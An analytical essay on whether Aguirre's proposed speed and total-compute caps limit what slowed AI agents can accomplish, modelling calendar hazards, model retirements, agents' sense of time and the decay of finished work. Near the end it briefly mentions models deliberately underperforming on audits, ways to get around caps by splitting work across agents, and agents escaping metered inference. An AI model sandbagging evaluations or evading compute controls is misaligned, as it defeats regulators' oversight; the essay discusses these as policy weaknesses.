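A rate cap lowers r, so it affects only the second term. For example, a job that takes 10 hours at full speed takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, when a cap slows the agent a hundredfold. With a calendar hazard of 1% a day, the slowdown multiplies the chance of success by about 0.66. The table shows the factor exp(−hL/r) for the same job at other speeds.

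| Slowdown | Elapsed time | Factor at 0.1% a day | Factor at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 0.9996 | 0.996 |
| 10 times | 4.2 days | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 100 times | 42 days | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 times | 14 months | 0.66 | 0.02 |

For current agents working without checkpoints, the first term, which covers the agent's own errors, is still far larger. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has a hazard of about 4.3% per hour of human work, and at 10 tokens per second it does about 34 hours of human work a day. Its own errors therefore add about 1.5 to the exponent each day, while a calendar hazard of 1% a day adds 0.01. The two terms would be equal at a horizon of about 2,400 hours, which agents would reach in a little over two years at the recent pace of growth. With checkpoints, the calendar hazard matters sooner, because most of the agent's own errors become easy to repair but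 the world keeps changing.

The formula also treats every calendar failure as fatal, but most outside changes don't have to be. A price rise does no harm if the agent checks the price before ordering. It makes more sense to think of h as the rate of relevant changes multiplied by the chance that the agent mishandles one.

### When the model itself goes away

Of these changes, the retirement of a hosted model is the easiest to put a date on, because companies publish the schedule. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail and that Anthropic will give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The August 2025 version set a standard notice of at least six months and guaranteed at launch that a model would stay available for at least a year.

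OpenAI gave six months' notice for a group of models that it will shut down in April 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows the same notice period for some older audio models. Two threads on its developer forum, *Deprecation notice* and *Clarification needed*, give more shutdown dates. The lifetimes below are counted from the date in each model's name.

| Model | Date in its name | Shutdown | Lifetime |
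|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio preview | December 2024 | July 2026 | 19 months |
| Computer-use preview | March 2025 | July 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | April 2027 | 12 months |

The table covers only models that already have a shutdown date, so it leaves out any that last longer. Still, if these lifetimes are typical, the insurance project would need one or two replacements even if it started with a brand-new model. The first Fermat run, stretched over 19 years, would need about 14.

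One retirement in 16 months averages about 0.2% a day, but that average is misleading because retirements aren't random. An operator who starts the 42-day job on a Claude model with no announced retirement date knows the model will be available until the job ends, because the notice period is 60 days. An operator who doesn't read the notices could start the job on a model that will be retired before it finishes. The workflow-automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.

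Changing the model's name in a settings file takes a minute, but checking whether the new model behaves the same way takes longer, and Anthropic recommends testing replacements well before the retirement date. In the experiments on inherited goal drift, some models continued the drift of the model they replaced, which is one reason to test. But the replacement will usually be more capable. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a model released 16 months later would have a horizon about 20 times as long, so the hazard per unit of work would fall during a slow project, but not during the same project if a fast agent finished it in a month.

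Operators can also avoid forced retirement by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Retiring a closed model ends access to it but doesn't destroy it. According to endoflife.date, which tracks software support periods, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its public models and may offer old ones again.

Interfaces can also be withdrawn during a project. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the date to shut down a feature that let developers store reusable prompts on its servers. If the insurance agent's standing instructions were stored there, someone would have to move them, even though neither the model nor the project had changed. Changes in prices, permissions and staff have no comparable schedule, and their rates will differ between projects, so the 1% a day in the example is only an illustration.

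### Agents that mostly wait

Developers already run agents whose tasks take weeks. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* distinguishes keeping an agent running from reasoning over many dependent steps.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) points out that an "always-on" agent is asleep most of the time and uses no tokens while it sleeps. An event, such as a message or a scheduled time, wakes it. The agent does its task, saves what happened and goes back to sleep. Each of these stretches of work is a run.

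The harness needs five parts for this: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox is usually a database table where every event source writes its messages and a separate program reads them. If the sources called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. An inbox is especially useful for a slowed agent because several events may arrive while it is still working on the first.

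*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes how an agent that runs for weeks can recover from a crash. Its example is an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. With durable execution, the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from the beginning but takes the results of completed steps from the record, so the agent doesn't have to ask for the quotes again.

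Replay restores what the agent knew, which may no longer be true. The recorded quote may be out of date, and Prakash notes that a supplier may raise the price even after the order is placed. He stresses that durable execution does not guarantee correctness. He says the problems it leaves to the harness include outcomes the agent never sees, conditions that change during the wait, memory, outside text that steers the agent, and changes to the program while a task is running. After such a change, the new version may no longer take the recorded steps in the same order.

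In work like this, the agent's speed hardly matters. If its steps take 10 minutes in total at full speed, slowing it a hundredfold would stretch them to about 17 hours, which adds only 3% to the 23 days of waiting. A fast agent faces nearly the same calendar hazards, because it waits just as long for the manager and the delivery. The formula's L/r counts only working time, so the waiting days have to be added to it.

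Sleep is a bigger loss for a slowed agent that has other work to do. Each hour it sits idle, it loses 36,000 tokens that it can't make up later by running faster. Aguirre's definition of the rate may be looser here, because it counts the time since the last output. Taken literally, it would let an agent that had waited two days use two days' allowance on its next reply.

Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), a harness built with MIT, takes the opposite approach and keeps its agents running continuously. A loop repeatedly prompts the model for its next thought, and messages from people enter the stream of thoughts as observations. The agent decides whether and when to answer. The institute's staff shared one of these agents, Audel, for a few weeks. Without being asked, Audel reviewed two colleagues' unfinished code and found a hardcoded model name, which stops working when a company retires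 the model.

An agent that keeps looking around may therefore notice changes that don't trigger an event. But Headlong's developers advise setting a spending limit, because the agent thinks around the clock about whatever it finds interesting. In a slowed agent, these thoughts would also take time away from its work. If they used half its tokens, the insurance project would take six years instead of three, leaving twice as many days for outside changes to occur.

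### Whether agents notice that time has passed

A model has no clock running while it waits. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that the model can infer how long it has waited only from its next input, for example from a date in the message. While it generates text, it could in principle estimate the elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced, given its generation speed.

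Early tests found that models made poor use of timestamps. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on conversations in which an agent had looked something up and the user later asked a related question. People judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. After an hour, for example, an agent should look up a share price again but not the radius of the Earth. Without timestamps, the models agreed with people about as often as guessing would. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Adding instructions to the prompt helped most models only a little, but further training on such cases looked more promising.

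A newer experiment shows that an agent can know the date and still act as if it were earlier. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a user book an appointment, such as a medical check-up on May 6, and return 30 or 120 days after the appointment to ask how to plan the evening. The agents could check a clock. Four of the five models tested showed their reasoning, and these four checked the clock in 105 of 112 cases after the appointment date. Yet in 42 of the 92 answers that the researchers could classify, the agent still treated the appointment as upcoming.

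The models' reasoning usually had the facts right. In 116 of 346 answers across several versions of the test, the model wrote in its reasoning that the appointment date had passed but still helped the user prepare for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of these answers, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. When the harness supplied the clock reading, the error rate rose from 18 in 93 after a 30-day gap to 30 in 93 after a 120-day gap.

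When the harness supplied the current date, the date of the appointment and whether that date had passed, none of the 189 answers treated the appointment as upcoming. Ordinary software can compute whether the date has passed for every dated note in a project. But 54% of those answers contained words suggesting that the appointment had taken place, although nobody had recorded that it did. An agent on the insurance project could similarly assume that a planned approval had gone through because its date had passed.

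The conversations were invented and in Chinese, and another AI model judged the answers, so the error rate may not apply to other work. Still, the way an agent handles a change could matter a lot. If something relevant changed once every 30 days and an agent mishandled 46% of the changes, the calendar hazard would be 1.5% a day, and the 42-day job would have at most a 53% chance of success. If a line from the harness prevented these mistakes, the hazard from this source would be close to zero at any speed.

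Agents also have to judge how long their own work takes. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra ran 12 times as long and Fable less than twice as long. Some of Astra's time was idle, since 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed ended with the agent explicitly sleeping after it seemed to have finished.

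In a separate test, the agents estimated how long a finished run had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when its transcript contained timestamps and other clues. Without them, it was off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra and Fable by about 2.6. The agents had relied on these clues and had little sense of elapsed time otherwise.

Misjudging how long a task will take could be a particular problem for slowed agents. At ordinary speeds, all three models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes per task. If a speed cap made a 15-minute task take ten times as long and the agent still forecast 15 minutes, the work would actually take two and a half hours. Nobody has tested this, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave open whether such estimates depend on assumptions about generation speed. Telling the agent its speed might be enough to correct its forecasts.

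### The same agent at different speeds

Researchers have run the same agent at different speeds, but only on tasks that last minutes. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used 100 small video games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers slowed the games and left the agent unchanged, which alters their relative speed in the same way as speeding up the agent. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower and 57% at 64 times slower. When the games stopped between its moves, it passed 75%.

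*RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied the agent's own speed. Astra controlled a simulated robot in tasks with deadlines, such as pressing an emergency stop within a few seconds of a warning. Every token counted as elapsed time, at assumed speeds of 35 to 3,000 tokens per second. Astra's success rate rose from 5.7% at the slowest speed to 18.0% at the fastest, with little gain above 1,000 tokens per second. The slowed agent, at 10 tokens per second, would be well below the slowest speed tested.

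Older models were also sensitive to elapsed time. GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting solved none of the timed tasks in *ARE* (2025) when its generation time counted, but solved 34.4% when each action counted as exactly one second.

Slowness hurts only where the surroundings change quickly. *GTAGym* (2026) compared tasks in a 3D game with and without a pause while GPT-6.1 Sol chose its next action. Without the pause, the model's success at following, intercepting and evading fell to zero, but it still completed every on-foot and indoor navigation task because buildings stay still while it chooses a turn. The slowed agent takes 100 seconds for a step of 1,000 tokens, which is too slow for a car chase but fast enough for work at an insurer whose rules change a few times a year.

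Agents can also hand the urgent parts of a task to ordinary software. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write code, it wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. On the insurance project, a script could check prices, permissions and interfaces every hour and restart the agent only when something had changed. This would use very little of the computation allowed under the cap.

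None of these tests shows what happens to a project over weeks. There appears to be no published experiment in which one agent did the same long project at two speeds, with the same number of tokens, while prices, interfaces and people changed in real time. Until someone runs one, any value of h for a slowed agent is a guess.

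## When weak coherence makes a rate cap limit total work

Whether a rate cap limits an agent's total work depends on what stops the agent's progress. An agent stopped by its own mistakes gets as far when slowed as it would at full speed, but takes longer. If an agent's results go out of date over the months, however, a slowed agent can reach a point where it loses old results as quickly as it adds new ones, and the cap then limits how large a project it can ever finish.

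### Work that only takes longer

Independent tasks add up without limit, however short the agent's horizon. Suppose the slowed agent completes one-hour tasks half the time and almost always fails at anything much longer. At 12,500 hours of human work a year, it completes about 6,250 one-hour tasks a year and 62,500 in a decade, provided someone can tell the good results from the bad ones.

If errors, lost instructions and drift come with each step, they limit how much work an agent can do on a project, but the limit is the same at any speed. Longer coherence horizons, or checking the work in segments, would raise it for slow and fast agents alike.

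The slowed agent's delay can still matter if the project has a deadline. If each attempt takes 100 million tokens and has a 1% chance of success, an agent running at 100 tokens per second can make 315 attempts in ten years and has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The slowed agent can make 31 attempts in that time and has a 27% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a successful one.

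### Results that go out of date

Now suppose that finished work goes out of date. On the insurance project, the agent might finish a module for motor claims in the first year, and the law on those claims might change in the second. The agent would then have to redo part of the module before it could complete the project.

Let W now stand for the stock of valid work, meaning everything the agent has done that is still correct and usable, measured in hours of human work. The agent does r hours of work a year, of which a share η (eta) is useful. Each year a share μ (mu) of the stock goes out of date. The stock then changes at the rate

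dW/dt = ηr − μW

At the start there is little to lose, so the stock grows by almost ηr a year. As it grows, so do the losses. An agent that starts with nothing has, after t years,

W(t) = (ηr/μ) × (1 − e^(−μt))

The stock levels off at ηr/μ, where all the agent's useful work goes to replacing what goes out of date. For example, if 16% of the slowed agent's 12,500 hours a year are useful, it adds 2,000 hours a year to the stock. If 20% of the stock goes out of date each year, the ceiling is 10,000 hours. Halving the agent's speed halves the ceiling to 5,000 hours.

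Suppose the insurance project needs 6,000 valid hours, which is three years of useful work for this agent. With 20% decay it takes 4.6 years, because the agent also has to redo old modules. At twice the speed, the agent would finish in 1.8 years. If a rate cap halved its speed, it would never finish, because the ceiling on its valid hours would be below what the project needs.

The ceiling limits how much of the agent's work is valid at one time, not the total it completes. An agent at its ceiling still does 2,000 hours of useful work a year. If its job is to answer customers' letters, last year's answers can go out of date without harm because the customers have already used them. The ceiling matters for a project whose parts must all work together when it is finished.

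Repairing old work usually takes less effort than redoing it. If updating an outdated module takes a tenth of the effort that went into writing it, offsetting the 20% decay takes only 2% of the stock's original effort each year, and the ceiling is then 100,000 hours. It is therefore most useful to read μ as the effort spent on upkeep each year, as a share of the effort that originally went into the work.

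### Decay that comes with the agent's own work

An agent can also spoil old results by adding new ones, as the agents that wrote the C compiler did when their new features broke old ones. The losses then depend on how much the agent does, not on how much time passes. If each hour of work spoils a share δ (delta) of the stock, the yearly decay μ equals δr, and the equation becomes

dW/dt = r × (η − δW)

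The stock now levels off at η/δ. The rate multiplies everything on the right-hand side, so it determines how soon the stock reaches that level but not the level itself.

Most real projects probably have both kinds of decay, which gives a ceiling of ηr/(μ + δr), where μ now covers only the decay that happens as calendar time passes. The table shows the ceilings, in hours of valid work, for an agent with η at 16%. The slowed agent is in the middle row.

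| Hours of work per year | 20% lost per year | 1% lost per 1,000 hours of work | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 940 |
| 6,250 | 5,000 | 16,000 | 3,810 |
| 12,500 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 6,150 |
| 125,000 | 100,000 | 16,000 | 13,800 |
| 1,250,000 | 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 15,700 |

With both kinds of decay, a tenfold slowdown lowers the ceiling by only 12% for the fastest agent in the table, but by 85% for the agent in the middle row. This is because fast agents' own actions cause most of the damage to their work, while slow agents lose more to the passage of time. Tightening a cap therefore lowers the ceiling most when the cap is already strict.

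All the decay rates in the table are invented. To find out whether a rate cap sets a ceiling on total work in practice, we would need to know how fast real results go out of date, and how much of that is due to calendar time passing.

### Forgetting in shipyards, aircraft plants and ambulance firms

Economists have estimated a similar decay rate for organisations. A shipyard or factory gets faster with experience, and the simplest model of this learning counts everything it has ever produced. Research on organisational forgetting instead lets old experience fade. In the form that David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, give for a whole firm, the stock of experience E in each period is

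E(now) = λ × E(one period ago) + new output

where λ (lambda) is the share that survives from one period to the next. This is the same model as the one for valid work, with time divided into steps.

The early estimates of forgetting were high. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly, so a firm's cumulative output greatly overstates what it still knows. The paper put the loss at 15% to 25% a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut that draws on a book by César Hidalgo. At that rate, a shipyard that stopped building would keep 3% to 14% of its knowledge after a year.

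Later work on the same wartime ships revised this sharply downwards. kingcnut gives the corrected rate as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave about half to two thirds after a year. The new estimates come from Thompson (2007), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, which used records in the US National Archives. Thompson himself concludes that the true rate "may well be zero". His data let him account for changes in the mix of ships the yards were building. A yard slows down when it switches to an unfamiliar design, and without that information the slowdown looks like forgetting.

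Something similar happened with aircraft. Lanier Benkard's influential study of Lockheed's production found substantial forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a challenge to it by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas. They compared costs before and after strikes at both companies, when assembly workers were away but managers and supervisors kept working. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to normal, which suggests that individual workers had lost some skill but the organisation had forgotten little.

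The three economists then built a model that included parts shortages, strikes and aircraft grounded for maintenance (airlines sometimes demand replacement parts from unfinished planes). It closely matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without including any organisational forgetting. The result for Lockheed's L-1011 is weaker because they had no data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute, but including these factors also greatly reduced the role of forgetting there.

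Using about 140,000 ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi, David and Brachet estimated that ambulance firms kept 70% of their experience from one three-month period to the next, which leaves about a quarter of it after a year. Staff turnover contributed roughly twice as much to the loss as individual workers' skills fading. They argue that poor records make both problems worse, because existing workers can't refresh their memories and new ones can't learn from those who left.

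If an agent added 2,000 useful hours of work a year and its results went out of date as fast as these organisations are said to have lost experience, there would be very low limits on how much useful work it could accumulate.

| Estimate | Share left after a year | Ceiling at 2,000 useful hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, 15–25% a month | 3–14% | 580–1,030 hours |
| Shipyards, 3–6% a month | 48–69% | 2,700–5,500 hours |
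| Ambulance firms, 30% a quarter | 24% | 1,400 hours |
| Shipyards, no forgetting | 100% | None |

But the studies measure know-how. Losing it lowers η, the useful share of new work, without reducing the stock of finished work, just as ships already built remain usable after the yard forgets how to build them. The effect may also be small. In the ambulance data, a paramedic with 50% more experience completed a run about 40 seconds faster, when the average run took 36 minutes, so losing half of one's experience is much less serious than losing half of one's finished modules.

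The causes of forgetting also differ. A model's weights don't degrade with disuse, so agents don't lose individual skill over time as people do. Compaction and fresh starts resemble staff turnover, since a newcomer takes over from someone with more experience, but they happen after a certain number of tokens rather than on a certain date. Only model retirement follows the calendar, and the replacement is usually more capable. These studies therefore lend little support to a high calendar decay rate for agents that keep good records. They also show that such a rate is easy to overestimate, since the largest early estimates shrank once researchers accounted for other changes.

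### Lehman's laws of software upkeep

Software provides better evidence about the finished work itself. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, studied how large programs change over their lifetimes, starting in the late 1960s with IBM's operating system OS/360. His *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* sets out eight laws that he arrived at over the following decades. They apply to what he calls E-type programs, which do a job in the real world, as the insurer's software does.

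Two of Lehman's laws correspond closely to the two kinds of decay. The law of continuing change holds that a program in use becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it, because the world changes and assumptions that were true when the code was written become false. This is calendar decay, though Lehman adds that installing a program also changes the work around it and so creates some of the mismatch. For example, an insurer whose new program lets staff settle simple claims in a minute will soon want to handle the complicated ones differently.

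The law of increasing complexity concerns decay per action, which comes from the changes that programmers make in response. As these changes accumulate, the parts of the program come to depend on one another in unplanned ways, unless someone works to keep the structure simple. Lehman argues that growth slows with age in both cases, because programmers either struggle with the complexity or spend effort reducing it that could have gone into adding features.

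The laws describe a direction but not a rate, and the evidence for them was thin. Lehman acknowledged that he had studied about five systems, with some twenty data points at best, and hadn't derived the laws from statistical models. Later studies gave mixed results. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes an analysis of 108 fairly small open-source projects, in which one group of 38 had become structurally more complex, and concludes that the law of increasing complexity does not always hold. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) reviewed the literature in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* and found that the validity of the laws was still in dispute after 40 years.

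However, few people would dispute that real-world software needs upkeep, and that need is enough to give the insurance project some calendar decay. The 20% a year in the example is a guess, and an insurer in a stable market might need far less upkeep.

### Decay in code written by agents

Two experiments from 2026 measured how agents' own changes affect their later work. Outside conditions stayed the same between tasks, so any decay came from the agents.

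*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build small programs and then extend them as the requirements grew, over three to eight stages. For example, an agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then must make it support other programming languages, then match patterns in the code's structure. An agent that builds Python into every part of the tool at the first stage has to rewrite much of it later. The agents never saw the tests that scored their work.

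None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of stages. "Structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already complicated, rose in 77% of runs, and redundant code increased in about as many. Mean cost per stage more than doubled from start to end. Harder requirements probably explain some of that increase, but it fits Lehman's description of growth that slows with age.

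Instructions to write clean code reduced initial redundancy by up to about a third. But the code got worse at the same pace as without them, and each stage cost 12% more on average. In the model's terms, better prompts improved the agents' starting point without lowering δ.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found a more specific cause. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once on code where human developers had made the earlier changes and once on code where the agent had made them itself. The task, agent and tests were the same, so the difference in results showed how much worse the agent did when building on its own work.

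Across five coding systems and two models, agents' completion rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14 points when the tests for all earlier changes also had to pass. Two thirds of the agents' own starting versions already failed some of those tests, and agents that built on the failing versions ended with all tests passing 1.9% of the time. But when their own code passed all earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did as well as with the developers' code, or slightly better.

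This suggests that much of the apparent decay consists of uncaught mistakes. Some of the failing tests were for tasks the agent had never solved, so part of the damage comes from low η and not from the loss of good work. Better checks would help in both cases. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents confirm all earlier tests still pass before considering a change complete, although the agents in the study couldn't have done this with the hidden tests. The agent on the insurance project could, because it can always run the old software and compare.

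The two studies' findings partly conflict on whether messy code matters if it works. Three changes may be too few for bad structure to cause trouble, particularly when the developers' own changes typically affected just 17 lines. The programs in *SlopCodeBench* went through more stages, and the agents had to design them from scratch, which is closer to a project of several years.

Messy code could also slow a project without limiting how large it can get. Suppose the effort needed to add a feature grows in proportion to the size of the program, and existing features keep working. The program's size then grows with the square root of the total effort, so the agent has to do four times as much work to double it. As before, only the product of rate and running time matters, so a slowed agent can build the same program as a fast one if it runs for long enough.

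### Results that last

Some results need almost no upkeep. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem will remain valid as long as someone keeps a copy of it and of the version of Lean that checks it. Moving the proof to a newer version of Lean took repairs, but only people who wanted to use it with newer mathematics needed them. Lehman's laws don't apply to such results, since nothing in the outside world can make the theorem false.

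With calendar decay of 0.1% a year, an agent that adds 2,000 useful hours a year has a ceiling of 2 million hours. It would take almost 700 years to get halfway there. After a century it would have about 190,000 valid hours, compared with 200,000 if nothing decayed. Over any period that people plan for, its stock of valid hours grows almost in proportion to time.

Many results of AI research also last, which matters for a rate cap meant to prevent runaway self-improvement. An algorithm that trains a model with half the computation still does so ten years later, even if someone has since found a better one. Decay over calendar time would limit the total work of a slowed agent that maintains an insurer's software, but it would hardly limit one that looks for better training methods. Some parts of that research do go out of date, such as code written for a particular generation of chips.

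Operators can also keep a project's work from going out of date by freezing its goal. The insurer could ask the agent to reproduce the old software as it was on the first day and ignore every later change in the rules. At the end, the agent would have three years of changes to catch up on, but it could make each of them once, in a finished program, and skip any rule that had come and gone. This would not work for an agent that manages investments or runs a shop, because its goal cannot be frozen.

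### Doing more under the same cap

The ceiling ηr/μ is proportional to η, the useful share of an agent's work. If a cap halves an agent's rate and a better harness doubles the useful share, the ceiling stays the same. In the example, η starts at 16%, so it could rise about sixfold, to 100%, which would raise the slowed agent's ceiling from 10,000 to 62,500 hours.

The rate of work can also rise under a fixed cap, because the law would limit computation, not work. A smaller model that does the same job produces more tokens per second under the same limit. *Keep the Future Human* cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, and acknowledges that a computation limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable AI systems improved that fast.

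After three years at that pace, an agent under a fixed cap would do about 16 times as much work per year. As long as the improvement continued, its stock of valid work would keep growing without leveling off. Aguirre's proposal lets an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. To hold the amount of work constant, the agency would have to cut the limit by 60% every year.

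Stopping the training of new models wouldn't prevent this. The AI Futures Project considers a rule requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would amount to a pause on more capable models. It lists human researchers' continued improvements to inference efficiency as one of the rule's main weaknesses.

### Aguirre's cap on total computation

Besides a cap on speed, Aguirre proposes that governments limit the total computation that goes into any output of an AI model to 10^27 FLOP. The total includes training the model, preparing its data and running it, as well as the computation used by any other AI system whose output contributed to the result. Because this cap applies to accumulated computation, it might seem to limit total work in a way that a rate cap can't.

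For a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, nearly all of the total computation comes from training. If an agent has memory, its notes from last month influence what it writes today, so under Aguirre's definitions the computation behind those notes counts too. The total therefore grows for as long as the agent works on the project.

Suppose developers trained the agent's model with 10^26 FLOP. The cap leaves 9×10^26 FLOP for everything the agent does afterwards. At Aguirre's maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, this lasts 104 days. At 10^18 it lasts 28.5 years, and at 10^15 about 28,500 years. The slowed agent, at 2×10^13 FLOP per second, could continue for 1.4 million years. The second cap therefore limits very fast agents with long memories but has practically no effect on slow ones.

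Even the fast agent does a lot of work first. For a model with a trillion active parameters, 9×10^26 FLOP is enough for 450 trillion tokens, or about 75,000 times the output of the first Fermat run.

A lower total would not solve this, because training a model uses far more computation than running a slow agent. In ten years the slowed agent produces about 3 billion tokens, which takes 6×10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train its model. A total low enough to stop the agent after ten years would barely exceed the training computation, so it would also forbid every model that took slightly more to train. A limit on the work of slow agents has to count the computation used to run them separately from the computation used for training.

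The second cap could limit a slow project if the operator replaces the model partway through, because the old model's notes still influence the new model's output. Read literally, Aguirre's definitions then count the training of both. Ten models trained separately with 10^26 FLOP each would use up the whole allowance. With a new model every 16 months, the tenth would arrive after 12 years. At the slowed agent's pace, the first Fermat run would take 19 years, need about 15 models and exceed the cap.

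An operator could avoid this by keeping one open-weight model throughout, or by using models that share most of their training, since shared training would count only once. The count also stops at significant human changes, as it does for the rate. If an employee thoroughly revised the project's notes before each handover, the earlier computation might no longer count. Aguirre does not define "significant", so a regulator would have to decide how much editing is enough.

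### Relying on weak coherence

Capping speed and relying on weak coherence to limit total work would work best for a project whose parts all have to be valid together, whose surroundings change quickly, and whose repairs take nearly as much work as the original. The cap would also have to be strict. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second allows five million times the slowed agent's output. If copies of the agent could share the work efficiently, the ceiling in the example would rise from 10,000 hours to 50 billion, or about 25 million working years, and calendar decay would not limit any project of practical interest.

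A strict cap would need constant adjustment. Suppose a regulator wants to prevent projects that need more than 10,000 valid hours, and chooses 10 tokens per second because today's agents have a useful share of 16% and lose 20% a year. Then someone writes a harness that doubles the useful share and halves the upkeep, which raises the ceiling to 40,000 hours. The regulator would have to find out that the harness exists and then cut the limit to 2.5 tokens per second to bring the ceiling back down.

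Harnesses are the weakest point in this plan, because developers can improve them without a large training run. The first Fermat run was going badly until the agents got a shared graph of the project, and one line about dates stopped agents from treating past appointments as upcoming. A regulator who monitors chips and training runs wouldn't notice either change. Harnesses are also ordinary software, so developers can easily copy and share them.

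The regulator would therefore have to measure coherence directly and repeatedly. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments learn to measure the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, and adjust their rules to the results. It expects some companies might make their models deliberately underperform, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this. Measuring coherence would be harder. A test with a poor harness would make an agent look less capable than it is. Auditors could run an agent at full speed for a billion tokens to see how its own errors build up, but they would have to wait three years to see how it handles three years of changes in insurance law.

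People could also get around the cap by substantially rewriting whatever passes between agents. Ten agents separated this way may count as ten systems, each with its own allowance. The project would then get ten times the work each year, and its calendar ceiling would be ten times as high, minus whatever is lost in the handovers. Aguirre might accept this because it keeps people closely involved, but it shows that the cap alone doesn't determine the size of a project.

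A regulator can limit total work more directly through metered inference, which *Keep the Future Human* describes. A chip runs only a licensed amount of computation, or possibly a licensed number of tokens, and then needs new permission. The slowed agent would use up a licence for 100 million tokens every four months, and the regulator could then review the agent and refuse to renew the licence. This limit would hold whether or not the agent was coherent, and however long its results stayed valid.

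But metering is as hard to enforce as a strict cap, because a slowed agent can run on a few machines. Weak coherence would still hinder an agent that escaped the meter, until a better harness became available to download.
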